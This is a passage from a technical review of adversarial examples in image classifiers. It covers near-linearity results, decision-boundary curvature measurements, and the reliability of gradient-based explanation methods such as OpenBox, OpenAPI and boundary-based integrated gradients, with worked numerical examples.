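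That fraction limits the error of a linear estimate. If the gradient of the score difference changes by at most 20% within the relevant distance, a step of length r changes the score difference by at most 1.2·r‖∇g‖, and a step straight along the gradient changes it by at least 0.8·r‖∇g‖. The true distance to the boundary is therefore between 0.83 and 1.25 times the linear estimate, |g| / ‖∇g‖. The two-input example does not meet this condition at (0.5, −0.1), because crossing the nearby kink changes the gradient from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1), a change of 100%.

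### What is proved for random networks

Bubeck and colleagues proved that near-linearity holds at the middle scale for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They write the network as

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_l ψ(w_l·x),

where k is the number of units, ψ is the activation function, each a_l is +1 or −1 at random, and each w_l is a random vector of length about 1. For smooth activation functions, the argument rests on three estimates:

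1. The score f(x) is typically about 1 in size. The k terms have random signs, so their sum is only about √k, which the factor 1/√k cancels.
2. The gradient also has a roughly constant length, for the same reason.
3. The second derivative in any direction is at most about 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors, because each w_l spreads its length over d features and the random signs again cancel.

A move of length R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, which is small when R is much smaller than √d. Since the score f is about 1 and the gradient's length is constant, a single gradient step of constant length, about 1/√d of the input's length, is enough to change the sign of f.

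ReLU units have no useful second derivative, so the proof bounds how many units switch and their combined effect. For an input the size of a CIFAR image, we estimate that a step of length 1 at right angles to the input turns it by about 1/55 of a radian, which switches about 0.6% of the units. In a layer of 10,000 units, the step crosses about 57 kinks, but the gradient changes by about 11% of its length because each unit contributes little and the contributions have random signs. In the two-input example, a single kink changes the gradient by 100%. The number of kinks on a path is therefore a poor guide to how nonlinear the network is along it.

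The ReLU theorem applies to very large dimensions. It requires many more units than the number of features, d, but the width must also grow more slowly than an exponential of d. If we set the theorem's unspecified constants to 1, no width satisfies both conditions for a CIFAR-sized input. In experiments, however, a gradient step changed the output's sign for all the random inputs tested on networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 features and units. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed to be larger.

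*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to random ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The proof requires even larger networks. With l hidden layers, the narrowest layer must be wider than roughly the 240l-th power of the logarithm of the widest, which no practical network satisfies. The paper also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because if the depth grows as a suitable power of the number of features, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

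Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much wider range of activation functions, but proved near-linearity only along the gradient's direction. This is enough for an attack, which needs only one path across the boundary. It does not show that the path is the shortest, because the gradient could change quickly in other directions.

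Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Networks do stay nearly linear under lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) uses this linearity to show that such networks remain vulnerable to adversarial examples whatever the training algorithm.

Melamed and colleagues prove a result for networks whose weights can move further. They assume one hidden layer and training data that lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Gradient descent changes each hidden unit's weights only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. The network therefore stays nearly linear in the perpendicular directions. Earlier work proved that adversarial examples exist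 in those directions. The proof does not cover directions within the subspace, along which the training inputs differ. It also requires a smooth activation function whose slope never falls below a positive constant, which excludes ReLU.

### Counting kinks between an image and its adversarial example

For a trained ReLU network, it is possible to find every kink on the line between two inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, introduced an algorithm for this called ExactLine. It passes the line segment through the network one layer at a time. An affine layer turns a segment into another segment, so it adds no kinks. At a ReLU layer, suppose that unit i receives the value Q_i at one end of the segment and R_i at the other. If the signs differ, the value reaches zero at the fraction

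−Q_i / (R_i − Q_i)

of the way along. ExactLine cuts the segment at each such point and then passes every part separately to the next layer.

In the two-input example, take the line from (−1, 1) to (3, −1). The first feature reaches zero a quarter of the way along and the second halfway, which divides the line into three parts on which the network is affine. The score difference g is 1 at the start, 1.5 at the first of these points, 1 at the second and −1 at the end. It reaches zero three quarters of the way along, at (2, −0.5), and the predicted class changes there. The number of parts could grow rapidly with depth, but Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes only seconds for networks with over 60,000 units. They also used it to calculate exact averages of gradients along a path.

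They then tested networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they drew one line to an adversarial example made by FGSM and another to a random change of the same size. They measured the density of affine parts on each line, meaning the number of parts divided by the line's length. The line to the adversarial example typically crossed many linear regions, and its density was usually higher than the random line's. For the ordinarily trained network on one of the datasets, the median ratio of adversarial to random density was 1.36. The difference was modest, though, and for a quarter of the images the ratio was 0.99 or less.

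Sotoudeh and Thakur take this as evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. They read Goodfellow and colleagues as assuming that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. They recognise that the explanation doesn't need this assumption, since it would be enough for the gradient to stay reasonably constant from region to region. So they compared the gradient at the image with the gradients in the regions along the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%.

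A 250% change in the gradient of the scores would rule out near-linearity. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the gradient at the image as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. That gradient grows quickly as a prediction becomes less certain, even when the scores are exactly linear. In a linear model with two classes, where the correct class's score starts 3 above the other's, the loss gradient between the starting point and the boundary differs from its starting value by about 350% on average, although the gradient of the score difference stays constant. If Sotoudeh and Thakur used the loss gradient, their 250% could come largely from the softmax.

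### How much the gradient changes in robust networks

Melamed and colleagues, whose attack MALT ranks target classes by a linear estimate of their distance, measured the gradient of the network's output instead. They used two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench: Swin-L on ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 8/255. From each test image they moved in 100 equal steps, either in a random direction or along the gradient. After every step they calculated the relative change in the gradient since the start,

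α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

where N is the network and v is the total movement so far.

In random directions, α stayed very small on both datasets and varied little between images. Along the gradient, it was larger and varied more, as many small changes accumulated. The random movement changed every pixel value by the full limit, but the gradient movement changed only the value with the largest derivative by that much. The gradient movement was therefore usually shorter in a straight line, so a longer path does not explain its larger α. A test in random directions can make a network look more linear than it is along the gradient, the direction that matters most to an attacker.

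The average α along the gradient was nearly the same for both networks, although the ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many features. Melamed and colleagues regard this as support for near-linearity at the middle scale, but the support is weak because the networks also differ in architecture, training data and permitted change. The formal condition also requires α to shrink towards zero as the number of features grows, so a constant α would not meet it.

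They also plotted the logits of several images on the way to an adversarial example. The curves were close to the straight lines that the gradient at the image predicts. The logits were less linear for an image where AutoAttack found no adversarial example. Swin-L is a transformer with softmax attention, so it is not piecewise linear, but these plots and measurements still show some near-linearity.

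Sotoudeh and Thakur's results do not contradict these findings. A path can cross many kinks while the gradient changes little, and the large gradient changes they report may be in the gradient of the loss. The networks also differ, because Melamed and colleagues tested only adversarially trained ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that training against attacks reduced the number of affine parts on a line by up to a factor of five. The largest reductions came from DiffAI, a training method that bounds the network's output over a whole neighbourhood of each input.

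The case for near-linearity is therefore strongest for robust networks. For ordinarily trained ones, Guo and colleagues' attacks on VGG-19 are evidence against it, because multi-step attacks succeeded much more often than single-step attacks.

### Near-linearity can disappear during training

Adversarial training doesn't always make a network more linear. Training on single-step FGSM attacks takes less compute than training on multi-step attacks, but it can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) traced this to the network no longer being nearly linear. They measured linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random perturbation of that image within the permitted pixel changes. Gradient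 alignment is 1 if the loss is linear over that range and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular.

In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, its accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped sharply at the same time. Before the collapse, the multi-step attack had never raised the average loss by more than 5% above what FGSM achieved, so one step was nearly as effective as many. Afterwards, FGSM's step no longer led to harmful inputs, although such inputs still existed nearby. Because the network used ReLUs, it was exactly piecewise linear both before and after it stopped being nearly linear close to its inputs.

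*SORA* (2026) explains why the loss must become curved for a full gradient step to fail. If the loss kept rising along the gradient, the full step would still produce a harmful input, so the loss has to bend and fall back before the step ends.

One way to reduce the problem is to start FGSM from a random point within the permitted range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. The randomness itself doesn't help. They tested this by shortening the ordinary step from 8/255 to 7/255. With training stopped before any collapse, this gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for a random start and 36.35% for the full step. Training with a ten-step attack reached about 50.5%.

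Other remedies enforce near-linearity directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment, and this prevented the collapse even with larger pixel changes. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes a later method, ELLE, that compares the loss at two random points near the image with the loss at a point between them. If the loss is linear, its value at the point in between is the corresponding weighted average of its values at the other two.

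*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) attributes the collapse to shortcuts that defeat single-step attacks without making the network robust, and finds that these shortcuts distort the decision boundary. This account is compatible with the earlier one, because bending the loss around FGSM's step would be such a shortcut.

### Measuring the curvature of a boundary

Principal curvatures measure how much a decision boundary bends at a point. A smooth surface bends in each direction like a circle of some radius r, and its curvature in that direction is 1/r, or zero if it is straight. The principal curvatures are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions that includes those of greatest and least bending. For example, a cylinder of radius 2 has principal curvatures of 0.5 around its circumference and 0 along its length. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has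 one dimension fewer than the input space, so it has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

For the boundary g(x) = 0, the curvature in a direction u of length 1 along the surface is

κ = −uᵀHu / ‖∇g‖,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g. The sign is positive where the boundary curls around the side on which g is positive, and negative where it curls away from that side. With ReLU gates, the two-input example has g(x) = 2 − x1² − x2² where both features are positive. At (1, 1), uᵀHu is −2 and the gradient has length 2√2, so κ is about 0.71. This is the curvature of a circle of radius √2, as it should be.

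How much a boundary's curvature κ matters depends on the input's distance from the boundary. After a sideways move of length s, the boundary is about κs²/2 away from its tangent plane. If κ is 0.5 and an image is 0.2 from the boundary, a sideways move of 0.2 gives a gap of 0.01, or 5% of the image's distance. If the image were 2 from the boundary, a sideways move of 2 would give a gap of 1, or half the distance.

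This definition does not work for a ReLU network, because the boundary has zero curvature inside each flat piece and bends only at the folds, where H does not exist. In the original two-input example, the boundary turns by 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians, at (2, 0). Its average curvature is 0.785 over a stretch of length 1 around that fold, and 7.85 over a stretch of length 0.1. A curvature reported for a ReLU network must therefore be an average over a chosen distance or be measured on a smoothed version of the network.

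Researchers have used both approaches, according to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated second derivatives from gradients at points a small distance apart, while other researchers replaced the activation functions of an already trained network with smooth ones. Paiton and colleagues trained new networks with smoother units.

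### A few curved directions, shared between images

Fawzi and colleagues found in 2017 that the boundary near natural images is almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. The curved directions were largely the same for different images, and classifiers were most vulnerable to changes in those directions. They also found an asymmetry between positive and negative curvature, which they used to distinguish original images from adversarially changed ones.

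A boundary like this looks flat in almost any randomly chosen direction. The average curvature over random directions equals the average of the principal curvatures. If ten of the 3,071 principal curvatures were 1 and the rest were zero, the average would be about 0.003, even though the boundary would bend like a circle of radius 1 in ten directions. Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel in the average. A boundary can therefore be flat in most directions and still bend strongly in the directions that an attack finds.

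Shared directions may also explain universal perturbations, single small changes that make a classifier misclassify most images. In *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary is positively curved along the same directions for most images. Such a boundary curves around each image, so a sideways move in a shared direction reaches it sooner than it would a flat boundary.

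A universal perturbation can also come from a linear trend that all inputs share, even if the boundary is not curved. Bubeck and colleagues note that in their random ReLU networks, a step along Σ a_l w_l, which is the same direction for every input, would change the sign of f, as the gradient step does. Linear backpropagation in such a network would produce this direction instead of the true gradient, which is at about 45 degrees to it at a typical input, because linear backpropagation treats every unit as if it were on.

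Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) add, in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, that the directions in which image classifiers are most vulnerable are also those they rely on to classify correctly. Removing these curved directions would therefore make the classifier less accurate. Approximating the boundary well in most directions is also not enough for an explanation, because the few remaining directions may carry most of the information the network uses.

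### Boundary shape in many directions at once

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance and curvature of boundaries around CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the predicted class, then for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50 directions. The changed images had to stay within the valid range of pixel values. Some earlier studies instead clipped pixel values after choosing their directions, and Paiton and colleagues showed that the directions are no longer perpendicular after clipping.

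The study used 100 test images, ten from each class, and two architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, with an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of each. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given straight-line distance. The counts are calculated from the study's reported accuracies for ResNet-50.

| Distance | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
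|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, every image had at least ten perpendicular directions in which the boundary was at most 0.5 away. These distances are upper limits, as with any attack.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by the directions they had found. This distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions to the subspace, though the boundary was sometimes much further away between two of the original directions. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, which contradicts the older idea that they are isolated pockets or sharp spikes in the boundary. They reported distances only where the boundary point fell within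 the valid pixel range, as it did for at least 40% of the random directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the robust one.

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at ten boundary points for each of 50 images. Their networks used ELU instead of ReLU. ELU equals z for positive inputs and exp(z) − 1 for negative ones. Its slope changes continuously, so it creates no folds, although its second derivative still jumps at zero. Switching to ELU had little effect on accuracy, but it means the measured boundaries were not made of flat pieces. They leave activation functions such as ReLU to future work.

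They found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point. The boundary was more curved in the subspaces found by the attack than in random subspaces, which fits the pattern Fawzi and colleagues described. It was also more curved between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, meaning the boundary more often curved away from the image than around it.

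Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between test images. The effect was stronger in the subspaces found by the attack than in random ones. The type of training affected flatness much more than the architecture or the accuracy did. A smaller check with WideResNet-70-16, on ten images and eight directions, gave largely consistent results.

A boundary that is flatter in this sense may still not be better approximated by a plane at the distances that matter. The adversarially trained network's boundary was several times as far from the images as the ordinary network's, so its curvature would have to be lower by the same factor to keep the departure from a plane the same in proportion to the distance. Paiton and colleagues do not make this comparison. The ordinary network needs to be nearly linear only over a distance of about 0.1 for the gradient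 at many images to locate the boundary.

### How reliable the curvature values are

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies used incorrect formulas for curvature. They test this on a sphere of radius r, whose principal curvatures all equal 1/r. For a formula from Poole and colleagues (2016), they report an average error of 0.5 in two dimensions and 0.1 in ten when the radius is 1. But the formula gives the correct curvature in every direction along the surface, plus a zero for the direction perpendicular to it. The whole error comes from counting that zero as a wrong curvature, and with 3,072 features the zero would hardly affect the average.

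Another formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, fails the test more seriously because it does not divide the gradient by its length before using it to find the directions along the surface. If the error is only in the written formula and not in the code, the earlier measurements could still be right.

The formula in Paiton and colleagues' paper also contains an error. They describe the boundary by solving g(x) = 0 for the last feature as a function of the others, and one mixed-derivative term in that function's second derivatives has the wrong index. The sphere test cannot detect this error because the sphere's mixed derivatives are zero. They recommend rotating the coordinates for numerical stability, and the faulty term disappears if the rotation makes the last axis perpendicular to the boundary. The error may therefore not have affected their results, but the sphere test alone cannot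 confirm that.

### From small images to large models

Most of this evidence comes from small images. A full matrix of second derivatives has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR image and 22.7 billion for a typical ImageNet input. Methods that multiply the matrix by chosen vectors can estimate the largest curvatures without storing it, so size alone does not prevent measurements on larger models. But the results from small images may not carry over. On MNIST, where the images are even smaller, Paiton and colleagues found lower curvature overall than on CIFAR-10, but the adversarially trained network's boundary was more curved in the subspaces found by the attack.

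Melamed and colleagues' Swin-L results extend the evidence on gradients to full-sized photographs, but only for one adversarially trained network and changes of at most 4/255 per pixel value. None of these studies measured a language model, where the gradient would have to stay stable over the whole distance from one token's embedding to another's.

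## What the gradient at one input says about the boundary

Within the linear region containing an input x, a ReLU network's score difference is exactly w·x + b, where w is the gradient of that difference and b is a constant. A gradient-based explanation therefore needs the network to be nearly linear only when it makes claims beyond that region. This exactness is the strongest argument for using gradients as explanations, and at least two methods build on it.

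### Extracting the exact local model

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called OpenBox. For a given input, it calculates each logit's affine function as in the proof for ReLU networks. It also lists the inequalities that define the input's region and discards the redundant ones. The affine functions' weights explain how the network classifies inputs in the region, and the remaining inequalities explain why the input belongs there.

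Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on small greyscale images of clothing. One network separated ankle boots from bags, and another coats from pullovers. Each had only ten hidden units, which allow at most 1,024 activation patterns. OpenBox found 78 in the first network and 23 in the second.

The exactness test compared the local models' predictions with the networks' own on 600 test images per task. OpenBox matched the network every time. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an input, often did not, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The proof guarantees that OpenBox will match, so the test was mainly a check of the code. Matching the output at one input is also a weak test of an explanation, because many wrong sets of coefficients can do it. OpenBox's advantage is that its function remains correct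 throughout the region.

To test consistency, Chu and colleagues compared the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. For about half the images, the two sets of weights pointed in exactly the same direction, while LIME's explanations were much less similar. This result depends heavily on the size of the networks. In a version of the coat and pullover network trained to have sparse, non-negative weights, one region contained 98% of the training images, so the network was almost a linear classifier on those images. In larger networks, the regions around inputs are much smaller, and neighbouring images are less likely to share one.

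Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, extended the idea to models that users can query but not inspect. Their method, OpenAPI, uses the fact that the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities equals the score difference:

ln(p_i / p_j) = w·x + b

With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries at nearby points give enough equations to solve for them. But the equations almost always have a solution, even if the points lie in different regions. Take 2 − ReLU(x), which equals 2 at x = −0.5 and 1.5 at x = 0.5. The line through these two points has a slope of −0.5, but the function's slope is 0 for negative x and −1 for positive x. A third point at x = 1 reveals the error, because the function equals 1 there and the line equals 1.25. OpenAPI likewise adds one extra query. If the equations are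 inconsistent, it halves the size of the cube it draws the points from and tries again. Once they are consistent, the solution is correct with probability one.

Cong and colleagues tested this on networks with 484 hidden units, trained on images of digits and clothing. OpenAPI recovered the weights more accurately than the competing methods and needed an average of about ten rounds per image, or roughly 8,000 queries. The first round lets each pixel change by the full brightness range. By the tenth, the limit is about 1/500 of that range, half the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image. The exact explanation was therefore typically available only for a very small neighbourhood of the image.

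Rounding also limits the guarantee. Cong and colleagues note that very small changes to a confidently classified input produce almost identical probabilities, which makes the calculation unstable. If a service rounds its probabilities to a few decimal places, it could return the same probabilities for every point in a small enough cube. The equations would then be consistent but give a gradient of zero. With access to the weights, one backward pass gives the same local model without these problems.

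### From the region to the decision

An exact description of a region explains the decision only if the region contains the relevant part of the boundary. The two-input example, g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), is small enough for us to compare the gradient at an input with the gradient at the nearest boundary point.

| Input | Gradient at the input | Nearest boundary point | Gradient there |
|---|---|---|---|
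| (0.5, 0.1) | (−1, −1) | (1.2, 0.8) | (−1, −1) |
| (0.5, −0.1) | (−1, 0) | (1.3, 0.7) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

At (0.5, −0.1), the local model is 2 − x1, so x2 appears irrelevant. Lowering x2 never changes the score, and neither does raising it by less than 0.1. But raising x2 alone by slightly more than 1.6 changes the predicted class, as does raising x1 alone by slightly more than 1.5. An explanation that names only x1 omits a feature that is almost as effective at changing the decision.

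At (−1, −1), both features appear irrelevant because the local model is the constant 2. The model is still exact, but it contains no information about how to reach the other class.

OpenBox's inequalities help a little because they show where the local model stops applying, which a map of the weights alone does not. At (0.5, −0.1), they include x2 ≤ 0. But even OpenBox's full output does not show how the network behaves beyond that boundary, because a unit that is off contributes nothing to the local model, however large its outgoing weight.

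In both regions above where the gradient is nonzero, it is normal to a real piece of the boundary. In a region that contains no piece of the boundary, the gradient is normal only to the linearised boundary, which may not match any real part of the boundary, as Wang and colleagues point out.

### When the gradient is close to the boundary normal

Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which the gradient is a good substitute for the normal. Let x′ be the boundary point nearest to x. Suppose that the gradient at any point differs from the gradient at x by at most λ times the distance between them, at least as far out as x′. Then

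‖∇g(x′) − ∇g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x′ − x‖.

This follows because x′ is one of the points the assumption covers. The bound is useful only if λ times the distance is small compared with the length of the gradient, which means the network must be nearly linear between the input and the boundary.

A single nearby kink can make the bound useless. At (0.5, −0.1), the gradient changes by 1 after a distance of 0.1, so λ must be at least 10. The boundary is 1.13 away, so the error bound is 11.3, although the gradient has length 1 and the actual error is 1. At (0.5, 0.1), on the other side of the kink, λ is also 10 and the bound is 9.9, but the actual error is zero. The gradient can therefore be right even when the bound is large.

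Wang and colleagues expected adversarial training to bring gradients closer to boundary normals, because it tends to make networks more nearly linear around their inputs. They compared a ResNet-50's gradient at each image with its gradient at the nearest adversarial example they could find. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the two gradients was 59.9 for the ordinary network and 1.23 for the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it was 8.48 for the ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones.

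These figures depend on both the direction and the length of the gradients. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so Wang and colleagues must have compared gradients at their full lengths. Adversarial training tends to shorten gradients, and short vectors are close together whatever their directions. On CIFAR-10, the boundary they found was about nine times as far from the images in the robust network. If the score gaps were similar, the gradients would be about one-ninth as long, which would explain much of the 49-fold drop. Smaller score gaps in the robust network would explain even more of it. The results fit the theory, but comparing angles would be a better test because an explanation's ranking of features depends on the gradient's direction, not its length.

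### Explanations computed at the boundary

If the gradient at the input is unreliable, Wang and colleagues propose two ways to use the boundary instead. Their boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at the nearest adversarial example. Their boundary-based integrated gradients method (BIG) averages the gradient along the straight line from that example to the input, then multiplies each entry of the average by the change in that feature. Standard integrated gradients does the same calculation but usually starts from a fixed reference, such as a black image.

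For (0.5, −0.1), the boundary-based saliency map is (−1, −1), which gives both features equal weight. BIG starts from (1.3, 0.7), and both features fall by 0.8 on the way to the input. The first unit is on along the whole line and the second along 87.5% of it, so the average gradient is (−1, −0.875). The contributions are 0.8 for x1 and 0.7 for x2, which add up to the score of 1.5. For (−1, −1), where the ordinary gradient is zero, BIG assigns 1 to each feature, which again adds up to the score of 2.

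Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the labelled objects. The table gives two of their measures for the ordinary ResNet-50 and for one trained to resist changes of Euclidean length up to 3. The first measure is the share of all positive scores that falls inside the box. The second is the sum of the positive scores inside the box divided by the sum of the absolute values of all scores inside it.

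| Method | Positive scores inside box, ordinary | Same, robust | Positive share within box, ordinary | Same, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

BIG did better than the other methods in the table, though SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.55 on the first measure for the ordinary network. The boundary-based saliency map, which takes the gradient at the boundary instead of at the input, did no better than the plain one, even in the ordinary network, where the two gradients were far apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that an explanation should combine several pieces of the boundary rather than rely on one.

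BIG's starting point may also explain its success. An attack moves pixels in directions that lower the original class's score relative to the others, so when BIG multiplies those changes by gradients of that score on the way back, the contributions tend to be positive. This could explain much of the jump from about 0.5 to 0.87 in the last measure, and Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the reference point may be responsible. The boxes are also an imperfect standard. They show where the object is, but if a network relies on the background, a faithful explanation would highlight the background.

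The methods also require the nearest boundary point, which is NP-hard to find exactly for piecewise-linear networks. Wang and colleagues ran three attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the first attack found examples at an average distance of 0.412, and adding the second reduced this to 0.120. Explanations based on the first attack alone would therefore have used points whose average distance was more than three times as large, even though the attacks succeeded on 98.7% of images.

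On ImageNet, the search found an adversarial example for only 72% of images with the ordinary network and 74% with the robust network in the table. When the search fails, the procedure returns the last point the first attack reached, where the predicted class has not changed. So for about a quarter of the images, the boundary-based explanation may not have started from the boundary.

### Why one logit is not enough

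Even at the exact boundary point, the gradient of a single logit need not be normal to the boundary, because a function added to every logit changes that gradient but not the classifier. Give class A in the two-input example the logit 2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) and class B the logit 0. Now add 5·x2 to both. At the boundary point (1.3, 0.7), the gradients are:

| Quantity | Original gradient | Gradient after adding 5·x2 |
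|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | (−1, −1) | (−1, 4) |
| Logit of B | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Score difference | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

After the change, the gradient of A's logit gives x2 four times the weight of x1 and the wrong sign, so raising x2 appears to favour class A when it favours class B. BIG has the same problem if it uses A's logit. Its contributions for (0.5, −0.1) change from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.8 and −3.3.

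In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified the image classifier VGG19 by adding to every logit ten times the total activation at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. This left the output probabilities unchanged. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight areas of an image. When they took gradients of the logits, the highlighted area moved to the top-left corner, whether the image showed a football or a dog. It did not move when they used the probabilities instead. Anyone who publishes a model could make such a change, and a user who checked only its predictions would not notice.

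The same thing could happen by accident, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not penalise a function added to all logits. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit gradients usually look meaningful anyway because a classifier's logits implicitly model how typical an image is of each class. If so, a logit's gradient would point towards more typical images of that class, which is information about the data and not necessarily about how the network tells classes apart.

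To test this, they trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with an extra loss term that moved the implicit model closer to the data or further away. Moving it closer reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% but gave cleaner gradients. These gradients were also better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels that network didn't need. This supports their account, and also shows that an explanation can do well on a pixel-removal test even when it comes from a different network than the one it is supposed to explain.

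The gradient of a probability is unaffected by shared terms, but with more than two classes it mixes several rivals. A boundary explanation should therefore use the gradient of the score difference with the class on the other side of the boundary, as DeepFool and MALT do. The explanation methods are less consistent:

- OpenBox uses the weights of a single logit, so adding a shared function to the logits can change its explanation without changing the classifier.
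- OpenAPI works with score differences, since probabilities contain no information about anything the logits share. It then averages the differences over all rival classes, which can hide a feature. If the weights against two rivals are (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0), although the second feature matters more against either rival.
- Wang and colleagues define the boundary-based saliency map with the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Their argument for linear models concerns a two-class score, for which the gradient is the correct normal, but their definition for several classes loses this property.

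Replacing the logit with the score difference would fix both of Wang and colleagues' methods, and their bound would apply unchanged. It is unclear how much this would change their results, because the gradient of one logit may already be close to the boundary's normal in an ordinarily trained network.

### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose that none of these problems arises. The model is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere, and it is exactly normal to the only boundary. People can still misread it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple case with two measurements of brain activity:

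x1 = s + d and x2 = d

Suppose x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where s is the signal that distinguishes the classes, say +1 or −1, and d is an unrelated disturbance such as a heartbeat. The best classifier uses the sign of x1 − x2, because that difference equals s. Its weights, (1, −1), are equal in size, although x2 by itself contains no information about the class. If d = 3, x1 is 4 for one class and 2 for the other, and the classifier has to subtract x2 to recover +1 and −1. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor.

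A suppressor can have the largest weight. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues use two classes whose averages differ only in x1, with noise negatively correlated between the two features. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x1 alone and 0.04 for x2 alone.

The weights depend on the disturbance as much as on the signal. If the second measurement were 2d instead of d, the signal would still be only in x1, but the weights needed to cancel the disturbance would be (1, −0.5). *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows geometrically that when the direction of the disturbance rotates and the signal stays fixed, the weight vector rotates too.

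Suppressors are plausible in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may use age to correct for the patient's baseline. Its gradient would then give age a large weight, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that age affects the risk. Lighting could play the same role in photographs. *EXACT* (2024), a benchmark that uses artificial images with known informative pixels, found that explanation methods tend to highlight suppressor pixels as well.

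More elaborate explanation methods do not necessarily avoid the problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated the explanations that several methods give for the best classifier on data with one informative feature and one suppressor. In that classifier, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s1 and s2 are the noise's standard deviations. With equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 80% as large in magnitude as the informative feature's. Methods that remove or shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy also assign importance to the suppressor.

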